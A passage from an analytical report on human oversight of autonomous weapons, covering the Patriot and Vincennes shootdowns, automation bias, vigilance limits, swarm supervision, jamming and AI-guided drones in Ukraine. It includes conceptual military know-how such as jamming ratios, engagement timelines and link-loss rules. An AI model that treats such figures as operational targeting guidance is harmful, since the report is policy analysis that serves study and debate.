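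Patriot had a good reputation after the 1991 Gulf War. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, mainly because people have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said crew training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgement.

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, and events then unfolded as follows:

1. On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system that recognises friendly aircraft by their radio replies did not identify it as friendly. The battery fired and killed both crew members.
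2. The Army introduced new safety measures to put people firmly in control.
3. On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

In a separate incident, an American fighter attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. According to Breaking Defense, a defence news site, Patriot batteries made 11 launches in the campaign, so almost one in five destroyed an allied aircraft.

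In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita regard this as a commission error that the organisation encouraged, since operators had learned from doctrine, training and past success to trust the system "without question". John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that with a poorly trained crew it becomes "a de facto fully automated system".

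The operators' trust was one of several causes. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board found a chain of human and machine failures, including unsuitable displays and software. But a lack of formal authority does not easily explain the second shootdown, which came after the Army had strengthened human control. The crews had the authority to refuse, but lacked the training and information to know when they should.

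### USS Vincennes

Under Navy procedures, several qualified sailors work to identify each radar track, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might malfunction. But three years earlier, in July 1988, the crew of USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board.

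The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and its crew had been warned of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark. According to the CSET study, Aegis correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. People decided to fire based on those reports.

The Vincennes had a person in the loop at every step, and the mistake was human. Unlike the Patriot crews, its crew did not err by following a machine, and would have done better to rely on the machine more. Two studies that Lauren Kahn co-wrote describe the mistake differently. According to the CSET study, the crew did not seem to recognise the information on their screens, while according to the West Point study, they rejected it. Better displays might help a crew that misreads information under stress, but a crew that distrusts its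 displays may ignore better ones too.

The contrast between the services is useful, but it rests on a few accidents, and neither approach prevented a disaster. Patriot and Aegis also defend different things, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference came from policy.

### Unjustified distrust

The opposite of automation bias is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the machine is more reliable.

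Automation bias is harder to measure than it seems. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of rounds, for cadets and civilians alike, and conclude that it is much more common than automation bias. But they count as averse everyone who received correct advice and did not switch answers. This seems to include people who had already given the right answer, so the figure probably overstates algorithm aversion considerably.

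Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, surveyed American service members and found that they generally questioned the merits of fighting alongside AI systems in a hypothetical war with a major power. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes an experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges on what shapes trust in AI for strategic decisions. Such studies record what soldiers say about trust, which may differ from what they do with an actual recommendation. Skitka's students, for example, underrated their aid but still followed its recommendations.

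The harm caused by distrusting software depends on its advice. If an operator refuses an attack that software recommends, the usual result is a missed target. An operator who doesn't believe software that identifies an aircraft as civilian may shoot down an airliner. A crew under missile attack could die if it distrusts a correct warning. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study were less willing to reverse an identification as civilian than one as enemy. That is a desirable tendency, though a frightened crew might show the opposite one.

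### What review does to the error rate

A reviewer can make two mistakes, approving wrong targets and rejecting right ones. Suppose that *m* is the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *r* is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects. Then:

wrong share of approved targets = *m*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)(1 − *r*)]

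If a system recommends 1,000 targets and 90 percent of the recommendations are right, 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 10 of these errors and rejects nothing else approves 990 targets, of which 90, or 9.1 percent, are wrong, compared with 10 percent without review. A better reviewer, who catches 50 errors but also rejects 45 correct recommendations, approves 905 targets, of which 50, or 5.5 percent, are wrong.

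| Correct recommendations | Errors caught | Correct ones rejected | Approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 90% | 50% | 5% | 5.5% |
| 99% | 10% | 0% | 0.9% |

The second row describes a reviewer who rejects one recommendation in five at random. The approved targets contain, on average, the same share of errors as the original list, so a high rejection rate doesn't prove that anybody is checking. A high approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping either, because a careful reviewer will approve almost everything if the software is excellent. An army has to measure whether the reviewer rejects wrong recommendations more often than right ones, which it can do only if it knows which recommendations were wrong.

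Even the careful reviewer in the third row approves one wrong target in every 18. A reviewer would have to catch 91 percent of the errors to bring this down to 1 percent while still rejecting 5 percent of correct recommendations. Skitka's students caught about 35 percent of the wrong instructions. A reviewer who did the same here, and rejected nothing correct, would leave 6.8 percent of the approved targets wrong. A fixed percentage means more people as the list grows, as with Israel's Lavender software.

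In the last row, careless review of a machine that is right 99 percent of the time leaves far fewer errors than careful review of one that is right 90 percent of the time. This is a problem for supporters of human approval, because an army that only wants to avoid hitting the wrong people may do better to improve the software than the review. Review still matters for judging proportionality, and to anyone who thinks a person should make the decision even if that doesn't reduce errors.

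Better software may also weaken human review. According to a literature review that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite, people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Someone who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

### From the laboratory to combat

Experiments can establish that a machine's advice causes errors, because the experimenter randomly assigns who receives it. Skitka's comparison shows that students missed events because they had the aid, not because they were generally inattentive. Experiments can also compare remedies under identical conditions, which accident investigations can't do.

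The error rates themselves probably don't carry over to combat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. In Skitka's experiment the aid failed on 12 events in 100, and Holbrook's robot gave random advice. Users might soon stop trusting real software that failed so often, but people also find it harder to stay alert for rarer errors.

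Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure worsens automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, concludes from conflicting earlier results that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task or context. Most experiments also leave out features of soldiers' work, such as long training, knowledge of the area and personal danger. Experience is not a reliable safeguard, though, since one of Mosier's studies found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

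The West Point experiment, the newest military evidence, is also limited because it measured only commission errors. Participants had no chance to correct an answer unless they received advice, so the experiment did not test whether soldiers overlook refugees whom the software fails to flag.

Accidents are more realistic than experiments, but investigators study them because something went wrong. The Patriot record shows what happened when crews accepted a wrong classification. Nobody has published a comparable count of times a crew noticed such a mistake and held fire, so the record can't show how often human review works.

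## How much one person can supervise, and for how long

An operator who approves each strike at least has to respond to every proposal, but a supervisor on the loop doesn't. If the munition over the town mistakes a tractor for a tank, the farmer depends on the supervisor noticing the error without being prompted.

Under the illustrative figures used earlier, the munition makes about one wrong attack in every 70 searches of 15 minutes. Someone who supervised these searches back to back would see a mistake about once every 18 hours, and nearly two thirds of eight-hour shifts would pass without one.

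### Watching for rare mistakes

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more and more German submarines as their patrols went on, despite being well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his clock test, people watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council.

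Psychologists call this fall the *vigilance decrement*. In later experiments it was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. People also detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare. Some of the best-known experiments used about 30 signals an hour, hundreds of times more than the munition's supervisor would see, so the supervisor may well do worse than the participants.

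Watching is tiring. Participants in vigilance studies find the tasks mentally demanding, and harder tasks leave them more distressed and less engaged.

Researchers still disagree about what changes during a long watch. Klein and Feltmate's review of 75 years of research, *The vigilance decrement* (2025), discusses three possibilities. People may become worse at telling a signal from its background, they may want stronger evidence before reporting one, or they may stop paying attention to the display for a while. Any of these could let a mistaken attack on a farmer's tractor go ahead, but the remedies differ. A sharper image might help a supervisor who can't tell a tractor from a tank, but not one whose attention has lapsed. A supervisor who has become reluctant to interrupt an attack might need assurance that nobody will punish a false alarm.

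### The hardest moments with the least practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper mainly about industrial plants, argued that automation can make an operator's job harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which usually means monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. The difficulty then builds up as follows:

1. Skills and knowledge fade without use, so an operator who only monitors loses the ability to control the process.
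2. Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running.
3. The more reliable the system, the less often operators get to practise. The most successful systems may therefore need the most training.

Bainbridge also worried that later supervisors of automated plants would lack the skills of the first ones, who had been manual operators. Something similar could happen with weapons. Drone pilots who have flown hundreds of strikes by hand might supervise autonomous munitions well, but recruits who have only watched a screen might not recognize a doubtful target.

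Bainbridge also argues that if a computer makes decisions because it is better at them than people are, the person who has to check those decisions has "an impossible task". This applies only partly to munitions. It is true of a supervisor who has to check hundreds of radar calculations a second. But people are good at recognising tractors, so a supervisor with a clear picture and a few seconds to look can check the software's identification, even without following its calculations.

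### Regaining the picture

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is happening around them. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes it as perceiving threats, comprehending them and predicting what they will do next. The munition's supervisor has to see the vehicle, understand that the software has mistaken it for a tank, and foresee that the munition is about to dive. This depends on sustained attention, so a supervisor whose attention has lapsed has to rebuild that awareness before deciding anything.

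How long a person needs to understand a situation before taking control depends on what they need to know. Bainbridge reported that operators of manually run plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising a fleet of inspection drones, allowed pilots only 5 seconds to regain awareness before they took manual control for about 33 seconds.

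A supervisor might need only five seconds to see where a munition is and what is in front of it, but much longer to learn that farmers use the road every morning or that a refugee convoy is due. A supervisor warned 20 seconds before a strike could therefore have time to stop it, but not to work out whether they should. The army could tell supervisors to stop any attack they don't understand, but this would also stop some attacks on genuine targets.

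### How many drones one person can handle

*Fan-out* is the number of robots one person can supervise at once. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and *interaction time* is how long the person needs to deal with it:

number supervised = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each drone can run for 120 seconds unattended and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one person can handle 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7 drones. If the person also has to judge a target, and this takes 60 seconds, the number falls to 3. Time spent regaining awareness counts as interaction time, so it reduces the number further:

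| Attention each drone needs | Drones per person | Drones per person, with 10 extra seconds to regain awareness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds, for steering | 7 | 5 |
| 60 seconds, for judging a target | 3 | 2 |

These figures are upper limits. The person supervising seven drones in the first row is busy every second, and the formula assumes that the drones need attention one at a time. In a battle, they may all need it at once. If three drones find vehicles in the same convoy at the same moment, and each vehicle takes a minute to judge, nobody looks at the third for two minutes.

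Measured values for robots that people command one by one are similar. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) cites an earlier study in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about 8, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) cites a range of 8 to 12. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of only 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that couldn't.

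To supervise more drones, a person has to command them in groups. A 20-second order to 50 drones takes less than half a second per drone. Judging targets doesn't get faster this way, because 50 vehicles in 50 different streets still need 50 separate judgements, which take 50 minutes at a minute each.

Fewer drones would not necessarily make supervision safer. If each drone finds a possible target only once an hour, a supervisor with three drones makes one judgement every 20 minutes on average and, like the people in Mackworth's experiment, must keep watching for rare events. The same supervisor could also be idle all morning and then have ten vehicles to judge at once in the afternoon.

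### One commander and a hundred robots

The largest field test of supervision came from OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that developed swarms of small air and ground robots for fighting in cities. Taranta and colleagues, whose team at Northrop Grumman built one of the two swarms, reported that one user controlled 174 vehicles in the final exercise, held in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

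Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the other team and answered their title's question "Yes!" They recorded the heart rate, breathing, posture and speech of two commanders, and software estimated their workload from these every five seconds. About 3 percent of the 12,181 estimates counted as overload. The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, when a commander was struggling with a failing communications network. On the day important visitors came to watch, 16 percent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes counted as overload.

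*GURU* (2026), a paper on teams of aircraft, emphasises that the commanders' workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. Both descriptions are accurate, but the 3 percent figure warrants caution. Both commanders had helped develop the system. Their headsets left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues took the visual workload from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. Some of the vehicles were simulated.

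The commanders mostly assigned tasks to vehicles. A commander would choose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software could pick the robots and plan their routes. In Oregon State University's account, Adams compares this to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments. As the fan-out formula would predict, both commanders said that picking vehicles one by one added to their workload, and one described being "stuck in the mud" with no attention left for higher-level tasks.

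The exercise hardly tested judgements about targets. Printed tags, similar to QR codes, stood for enemies, civilians and bombs. A robot's camera read each tag and a look-up table supplied its meaning, so nobody had to decide whether a person was a fighter. Commanders sometimes sent robots against a particular enemy, but they already knew what it was. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less certain identification could increase the workload. The commanders also could not easily have looked for themselves. Earlier exercises had shown that live video was of little use because the images were poor, bandwidth was short, and robots inside buildings were out of contact.

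The commanders sometimes did not even know where their robots were. One recalled "flying blind" when position data arrived at least half a minute late, yet they kept issuing orders.

The exercise didn't test vigilance either. Commanders always had something to do, so the software never classified them as underloaded, whereas a supervisor of munitions might wait all day.

The ratio of one person to 174 vehicles also leaves out most of the people involved. The Northrop Grumman team had five roles: a commander who planned the mission, an operator who turned the plan into orders for the swarm, an engineer who monitored the robots and the network, a logistics officer, and support staff in the field.

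### Ratios in 2025 and 2026

Militaries usually assign at least one operator to each uncrewed aircraft, according to *GURU*, and armed forces and companies are trying to change this. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, January 2025) describes a demonstration video with ten quadcopters. The French company Thales has begun flight trials of a system that lets several drones work together under one operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced software that would let one operator control a mixed group of unmanned systems in several domains, according to *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

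Ukraine already uses a system at the front that lets one operator control several drones, though to deliver cargo. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), the operator marks an area on a map, software plans routes that avoid collisions, and the drones fly there without GPS. The operator switches between them and takes manual control only in the final minutes. The ministry credits the technology with helping one battalion double its deliveries within a month.

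The drones take off one after another, which should also spread out the moments when they need a pilot. If a flight lasts 20 minutes and the last 3 need manual control, the formula gives 17 ÷ 3 + 1, or 6 drones per person after rounding down. An army could organise strikes the same way and have a person look at each target in the final minutes. One person could then supervise closer to six drones than a hundred, and fewer if enemy vehicles arrived in groups instead of at regular intervals.

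Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), a Ukrainian commentary, criticizes the routine use of "swarm" for large Russian attacks with Shahed drones. An army can launch a hundred drones at once without any one person supervising them all.

### Shorter shifts, more people and alarms

Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the vigilance decrement, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also helped considerably.

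Shorter shifts require more people, because each new supervisor needs time to build up situation awareness. Suppose supervisors arrive 15 minutes early to learn the situation, watch for 30 minutes, and rest for 30 minutes afterwards. Each half hour of watching then takes 75 minutes of one person's time, so one screen needs two and a half people. An army that bought autonomous weapons because it was short of soldiers may not have enough people for this. The OFFSET shifts lasted up to three and a half hours, and on two of the two-hour shifts one commander's self-rated fatigue rose from 18 to 67 on a scale of 100.

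Adding people helps more when they divide the work than when they repeat it. In Skitka's experiment on automation bias, a second crew member watching the same instruments made no significant difference. In the last OFFSET shift, two commanders split the town between them. Adams and colleagues measured the workload of one, who never reached overload and felt that the split had reduced their workload. The other felt busier, partly because the two had to coordinate near the boundary.

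A team can also divide the work by function, with one person directing the swarm and others judging targets. If each drone needs a one-minute judgement after every two minutes of searching, as in the earlier figures, a hundred drones would need 34 judges. If each drone needed a judgement only once an hour, two judges could handle the work, provided the requests were evenly spaced.

Alarms can relieve people of constant watching. Bainbridge thought alarms were essential for rare events because nobody can watch effectively for long. But she warned that too many flashing lights confuse operators, and that somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Sound tends to hold attention better than a visual display, and using both works better than either alone.

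An alarm triggered by the munition's own recogniser would not sound if the recogniser classified a tractor as a tank with high confidence. If the alarm sounded before every attack, the supervisor would be approving strikes one by one, which invites automation bias. A more useful alarm would draw on separate evidence, such as a second sensor or a map of farm traffic, and sound when that evidence conflicts with the munition's classification.

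Training can make up for some of the missing practice. People who train with frequent signals do better later, even when signals become rare, so supervisors could rehearse in a simulator where the munition makes many mistakes. Bainbridge advised against planting extra failures in the real system, because operators would stop trusting it.

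## Engagements that are too fast or out of radio contact

Even a rested supervisor with a good alarm needs time to act and a working link to the weapon. An incoming missile may leave no time, and enemy jamming can cut the link.

### Seconds to defend a ship

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 25 km away, and the ship's last defence is a gun that opens fire at 2 km. The missile might fly at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, or at 900.

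| Time available | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From detection to impact | 83 seconds | 28 seconds |
| From detection until the gun fires | 77 seconds | 26 seconds |
| From the first shot to impact | 7 seconds | 2 seconds |

A crew with 77 seconds can check whether the object answers the radio signal that identifies friendly aircraft, and approve or refuse the shot. With 26 seconds, they can probably do this only if nothing else needs their attention. If four fast missiles arrive together, one person has about six seconds for each.

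A supervisor with a veto over an automatic gun has the same time if the alert comes at detection. If the first alert is the gun's opening burst, the supervisor has 7 seconds, or 2. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided automatic gun, fires 75 rounds a second, so a supervisor who takes two seconds to react stops it after 150 rounds.

A veto only helps when the gun has picked the wrong target. The fastest objects leave a person the least time to intervene, but they also give the least reason to doubt that they are threats, since no airliner flies at 900 metres a second. The more worrying mistakes involve slower aircraft, for which an early alert leaves more than a minute to intervene.

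Real systems have somewhat different ranges. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, one version of Phalanx in automatic control ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and engages them at about 3,600 metres. A supervisor has 18 seconds between ranking and firing for the slower missile and 6 seconds for the faster one.

### Approval, veto and the settings behind them

Bode and Watts (2021) studied 28 air defence systems in *Meaning-less Human Control*. Like Patriot, these systems can generally either wait for an operator to authorise each launch or fire automatically. In automatic mode, the operator has only a "time-restricted veto", which is unacceptable on Sharkey's scale. They cite an estimate that 89 states operate air defence systems.

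Aegis, which fires missiles at longer range, gives its crew more time than Phalanx. On some ships the two systems are connected, which, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lets the ship's command system control Phalanx's mode and the rules it follows. People still choose those rules, but they may do so long before an incoming missile appears.

Both leaving automatic weapons off and letting them fire have gone wrong. In 1987 the crew of USS Stark had a working Phalanx gun but had not activated it when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship, killing 37 sailors. The Navy then required automatic mode in combat zones, according to Military Machine, a site for military enthusiasts. National Security Journal's *The U.S. Navy's Last Line of Defense Is an Autonomous Gun* describes a Phalanx that destroyed a Houthi missile within a mile of a destroyer in the Red Sea, about five seconds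 from impact at 300 metres a second. Another Phalanx once opened fire on a friendly American jet.

### Does switching it on count as control?

People who think such guns are under human control usually point to the decision to activate them:

1. An officer judges that there is a threat and switches the gun to automatic.
2. The gun reacts only to a narrow class of objects in a small zone around the ship.
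3. The officer can therefore foresee nearly everything it might fire at, and has judged those things to be lawful targets.
4. Each shot carries out that judgement.

Bode and Watts reject this. They argue that human control over specific targeting decisions has become meaningless because operators can't deliberate at the speeds involved and each step of automation has left them with less to do. They consider control at the moment of use decisive, and say it requires operators to understand the situation and how the system selects targets, and to be able to question the targets it selects. They also worry that decades of practice have taught governments to accept a minimal human role, regardless of what diplomats write in Geneva.

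The argument from activation depends on its third step, which is plausible on an empty stretch of ocean but not beside a busy air route. The Navy's response to the attack on the Stark also weakens the first step, because an officer who must use automatic mode in every combat zone isn't judging the particular piece of sea. Activating a weapon therefore amounts to controlling it only to the extent that the officer could foresee what would follow. Otherwise the officer, like the one who laid the mines, is responsible for the weapon without controlling it.

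### From defence to attack

The argument from speed is much weaker for attacks than for defending a ship against missiles. A ship's crew cannot choose when a missile arrives and may die if they respond too late, whereas an attacker can usually wait until a person has looked at the target. Some targets do vanish quickly, such as a rocket launcher that will drive away in two minutes, but letting one escape is less serious than losing a ship's crew.

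Defence on land is a harder case than defence at sea. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (October 2026) reported more than a dozen AI-driven gun turrets near Kyiv. The drones they shoot at carry no people, so surrender isn't an issue. But whatever the guns fire falls back to the ground, so someone has to decide in advance which directions are safe to fire in.

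The label "defensive" can also be too broad. Bode and Watts note that Russia's arms exporter markets the AK-630M-2, a ship's gun for stopping missiles, as able to hit troops in the open on shore. A rule that permits automatic fire for defence should therefore specify the kind of target.

### How jamming cuts the link

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone watches its camera feed through goggles and steers by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so the noise reaching the drone compares with the pilot's signal roughly as follows:

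noise ÷ signal = (*J* ÷ *S*) × (*d* ÷ *j*)²

Here *J* and *S* are the strengths of the jammer and the pilot's transmitter, *d* is the distance from drone to pilot, and *j* is the distance from drone to jammer. Suppose the two transmitters are equally strong and the jammer sits beside a target 10 km from the pilot. When the drone is halfway there, the noise and the signal are equal. When it is 100 metres from the target, the noise is about 10,000 times stronger than the signal. Jamming therefore tends to cut the link in the last stretch, when the pilot would take a final look and might break off the attack.

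Pilots can change frequency to avoid jamming. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* (Molloy, 2026), a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, describes how Ukrainian FPV drones spread from two main bands in 2023, at 868 and 915 megahertz, to frequencies between about 300 and 1,200 megahertz. Jammers along the front could not cover the whole range. Digital links that hop between frequencies also resist jamming better than the older analogue ones.

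### A chosen target or a search

Another answer is *terminal guidance*, in which the drone steers itself through the last stretch of an attack on a target a person has already chosen. In one method, which Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov* calls "pixel-lock", the pilot flies the drone until the target is visible and marks it on the screen. The software then follows that part of the image and steers towards it, even if the radio fails.

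With on-board search, no person has seen the target, as with the munition over the town. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose its own target inside an area a person had drawn on a map to limit the search.

An engagement counts as terminal guidance if the pilot could have pointed, when contact ended, to the thing the drone went on to hit. If a marked truck drives behind some trees, two trucks come out and the software follows one of them, the pilot could not have done so, and the engagement has become a short search. This test fits the Group's 2026 characterisation, which excludes systems when people choose the specific target and the time.

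Terminal guidance still removes the operator's chance to cancel a strike. According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, on-board software in combat recognised targets at an average distance of 1 km. A drone flying at 200 km an hour covers that distance in 18 seconds. If the link fails at the start of that final kilometre and a child runs up to the target vehicle, nobody can call off the strike. Nobody can call back an artillery shell either, so this loss of control seems tolerable for a short flight, but less so as the distance grows.

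### What Ukraine shows

The best-known figures on terminal guidance come from a CSIS study of March 2025. It put the success rate of drone strikes at 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it, and said that armies needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These numbers are roughly consistent, since a drone that succeeds 12 percent of the time takes about eight attempts on average. But they come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the systems, and not from a published count of strikes. The study also counted a strike as successful if the drone landed within a reasonable distance of the target, so the figures don't measure whether the pilot had chosen a lawful one.

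A drone pilot from Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles moving over rough ground. In June 2025 neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI-guided drones at scale, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

That changed within about a year. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes how AI guidance spread among short-range drones in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026. The most prominent of these is the Hornet, an American-designed drone that costs about $6,000. In September, a defence source told the military publisher Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions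 in Russia strikes*). *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (RSIS, 2026) reports that analysts identified 130 strikes by drones of this class on Russian logistics vehicles in May alone. Neither figure shows how often the drones hit their targets.

It is unclear how often a person chooses the truck that a Hornet hits. Janes says the drone can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, and Axe wrote in May about Hornets that "autonomously hunt" for supply trucks. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* describes it as only partially piloted by AI. The same drone could be used both ways, so its hardware alone doesn't show how it is used.

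Evidence of on-board search is thinner but growing. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that in a 2024 trial his drones flew to the front with no video or radio link and killed Russian soldiers. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, according to AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, though his company has not repeated the trial. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the episode as unconfirmed. Kramer's *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said Ukraine had used strikes on Crimea to test a drone that chooses targets without a radio link, but had not mass-produced it.

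*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) concluded that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found a computer able to run recognition software, but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drone. Russia kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties.

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia, among them a 19-year-old student who was running away. Investigators found no antenna in the wreckage, and could read the software because Russia had not encrypted it. They concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks. Kramer (2026) reported their findings in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by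 AI*.

People chose the petrol station as the target, although the case is often described as a machine deciding whom to kill. Ukrainian officials describe the station as a civilian object. If they are right, a pilot with a perfect link could have carried out the same unlawful attack. Without a link, no one could see the people there and call off the attack.

### Keeping a person connected

A drone can also trail a hair-thin optical fibre, unwound from a spool on board, that carries the video and commands. There is no radio signal to jam, so the pilot can watch until impact. Fibre is the clearest evidence that jamming alone doesn't force an army to give up control. But the drone can't fly farther than its cable, the spool's weight reduces how much explosive it can carry, and the line can snag. The cable's limited length also keeps the pilot within reach of the enemy, and pilots have become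 prime targets.

Other links reach farther. Molloy mentions drones that use SIM cards and commercial mobile networks, and a satellite connection can work hundreds of kilometres away. But these links depend on someone else's network. *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (Euronews, October 2026) reported that Starlink outages could hold back Ukraine's interceptor drones.

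### What a weapon should do when the link fails

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon does when it loses contact. There are four basic rules, here applied to the munition over the town:

| Rule | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Nobody in the town comes to harm | Uses fuel, and may lead the enemy to the crew |
| Loiter until contact returns | A person can still decide | The munition is exposed, and its fuel may run out over houses |
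| Self-destruct or disarm | The search certainly ends | Debris or an explosion may hit people below |
| Continue | Jamming doesn't stop the attack | Nobody can react to new information |

A drone that loses radio contact may not need satellite navigation to return. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), some Ukrainian drones find their position by comparing the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images. If the drone loiters instead, it works better to back away from the jammer first. Retreating from 100 metres to 1 km weakens the noise a hundredfold, which may be enough for the pilot to regain control.

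The best rule for a drone that loses radio contact probably depends on what a person had already decided. If the pilot had marked a tank and the drone still has it in view, the drone could continue the strike for a few seconds. If nobody had chosen a target, it should break off. An enemy could then use jamming to stop searches but not strikes already under way, which is a smaller loss than letting every jammer defeat every drone.

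Whether this would satisfy a legal rule depends on what kind of intervention the rule requires. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), a commentary by the law lecturer Elliot Winter, lists proposals that range from "sufficient time" to intervene to direct control "at all times". Winter prefers the strict end of that range. Read literally, a rule requiring direct control at all times would forbid terminal guidance after a lost link and any missile that its crew can't redirect in flight. A "sufficient time" standard would let the drone continue against the marked tank, because the pilot could have refused before the lock.

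### Do rivals force the choice?

Fedorov made the case for delegation in Kramer's *Enter the killer robots* (2026), calling autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and predicting that countries with them would be protected. The reasoning behind such claims usually runs as follows:

1. A rival lets its weapons choose targets.
2. Those weapons act faster, or keep working when jammed.
3. An army that keeps a person in each engagement will lose to them.
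4. A state must defend its people, so it must delegate too.

The second premise is true in some settings. The third doesn't follow from it, because the answer to a rival's weapon need not be a weapon of the same kind. A ship's gun has the same 28 seconds to respond whether a person or a program aimed the missile. The defence against a drone that hunts for trucks is something that shoots down drones. Varenikova (2026), in the New York Times, reports that Ukrainian interceptors using terminal guidance made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Russian attack drones between November 2025 and June 2026. The pressure to let drones choose their own targets comes mostly from jamming, and terminal guidance or fibre-optic control removes much of that pressure. Valle (2026), in the Norwegian technology report *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, judged in June 2026 that full autonomy may be feasible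 but is hardly desirable for the military.

The military case for letting a weapon search for its own targets is strongest when those targets are moving and far behind the front. A cable can't reach a supply truck 150 km away, a satellite link may fail, and a pilot can't mark a truck they have never seen. But army trucks can look like civilian ones, so mistakes are also likely there.

Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, academics writing in Asia Times, reply that an adversary's conduct doesn't release a state from its own obligations under IHL. They are right, but that doesn't settle whether states may delegate, because they disagree about whether IHL forbids it. Schwarz and Dorsey also warn that delegation could harm the state's own interests, because a sensor error in a fast autonomous system could turn a crisis into a war. If both sides have delegated, nobody may have time to notice the mistake.

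## AI tools that recommend targets to people

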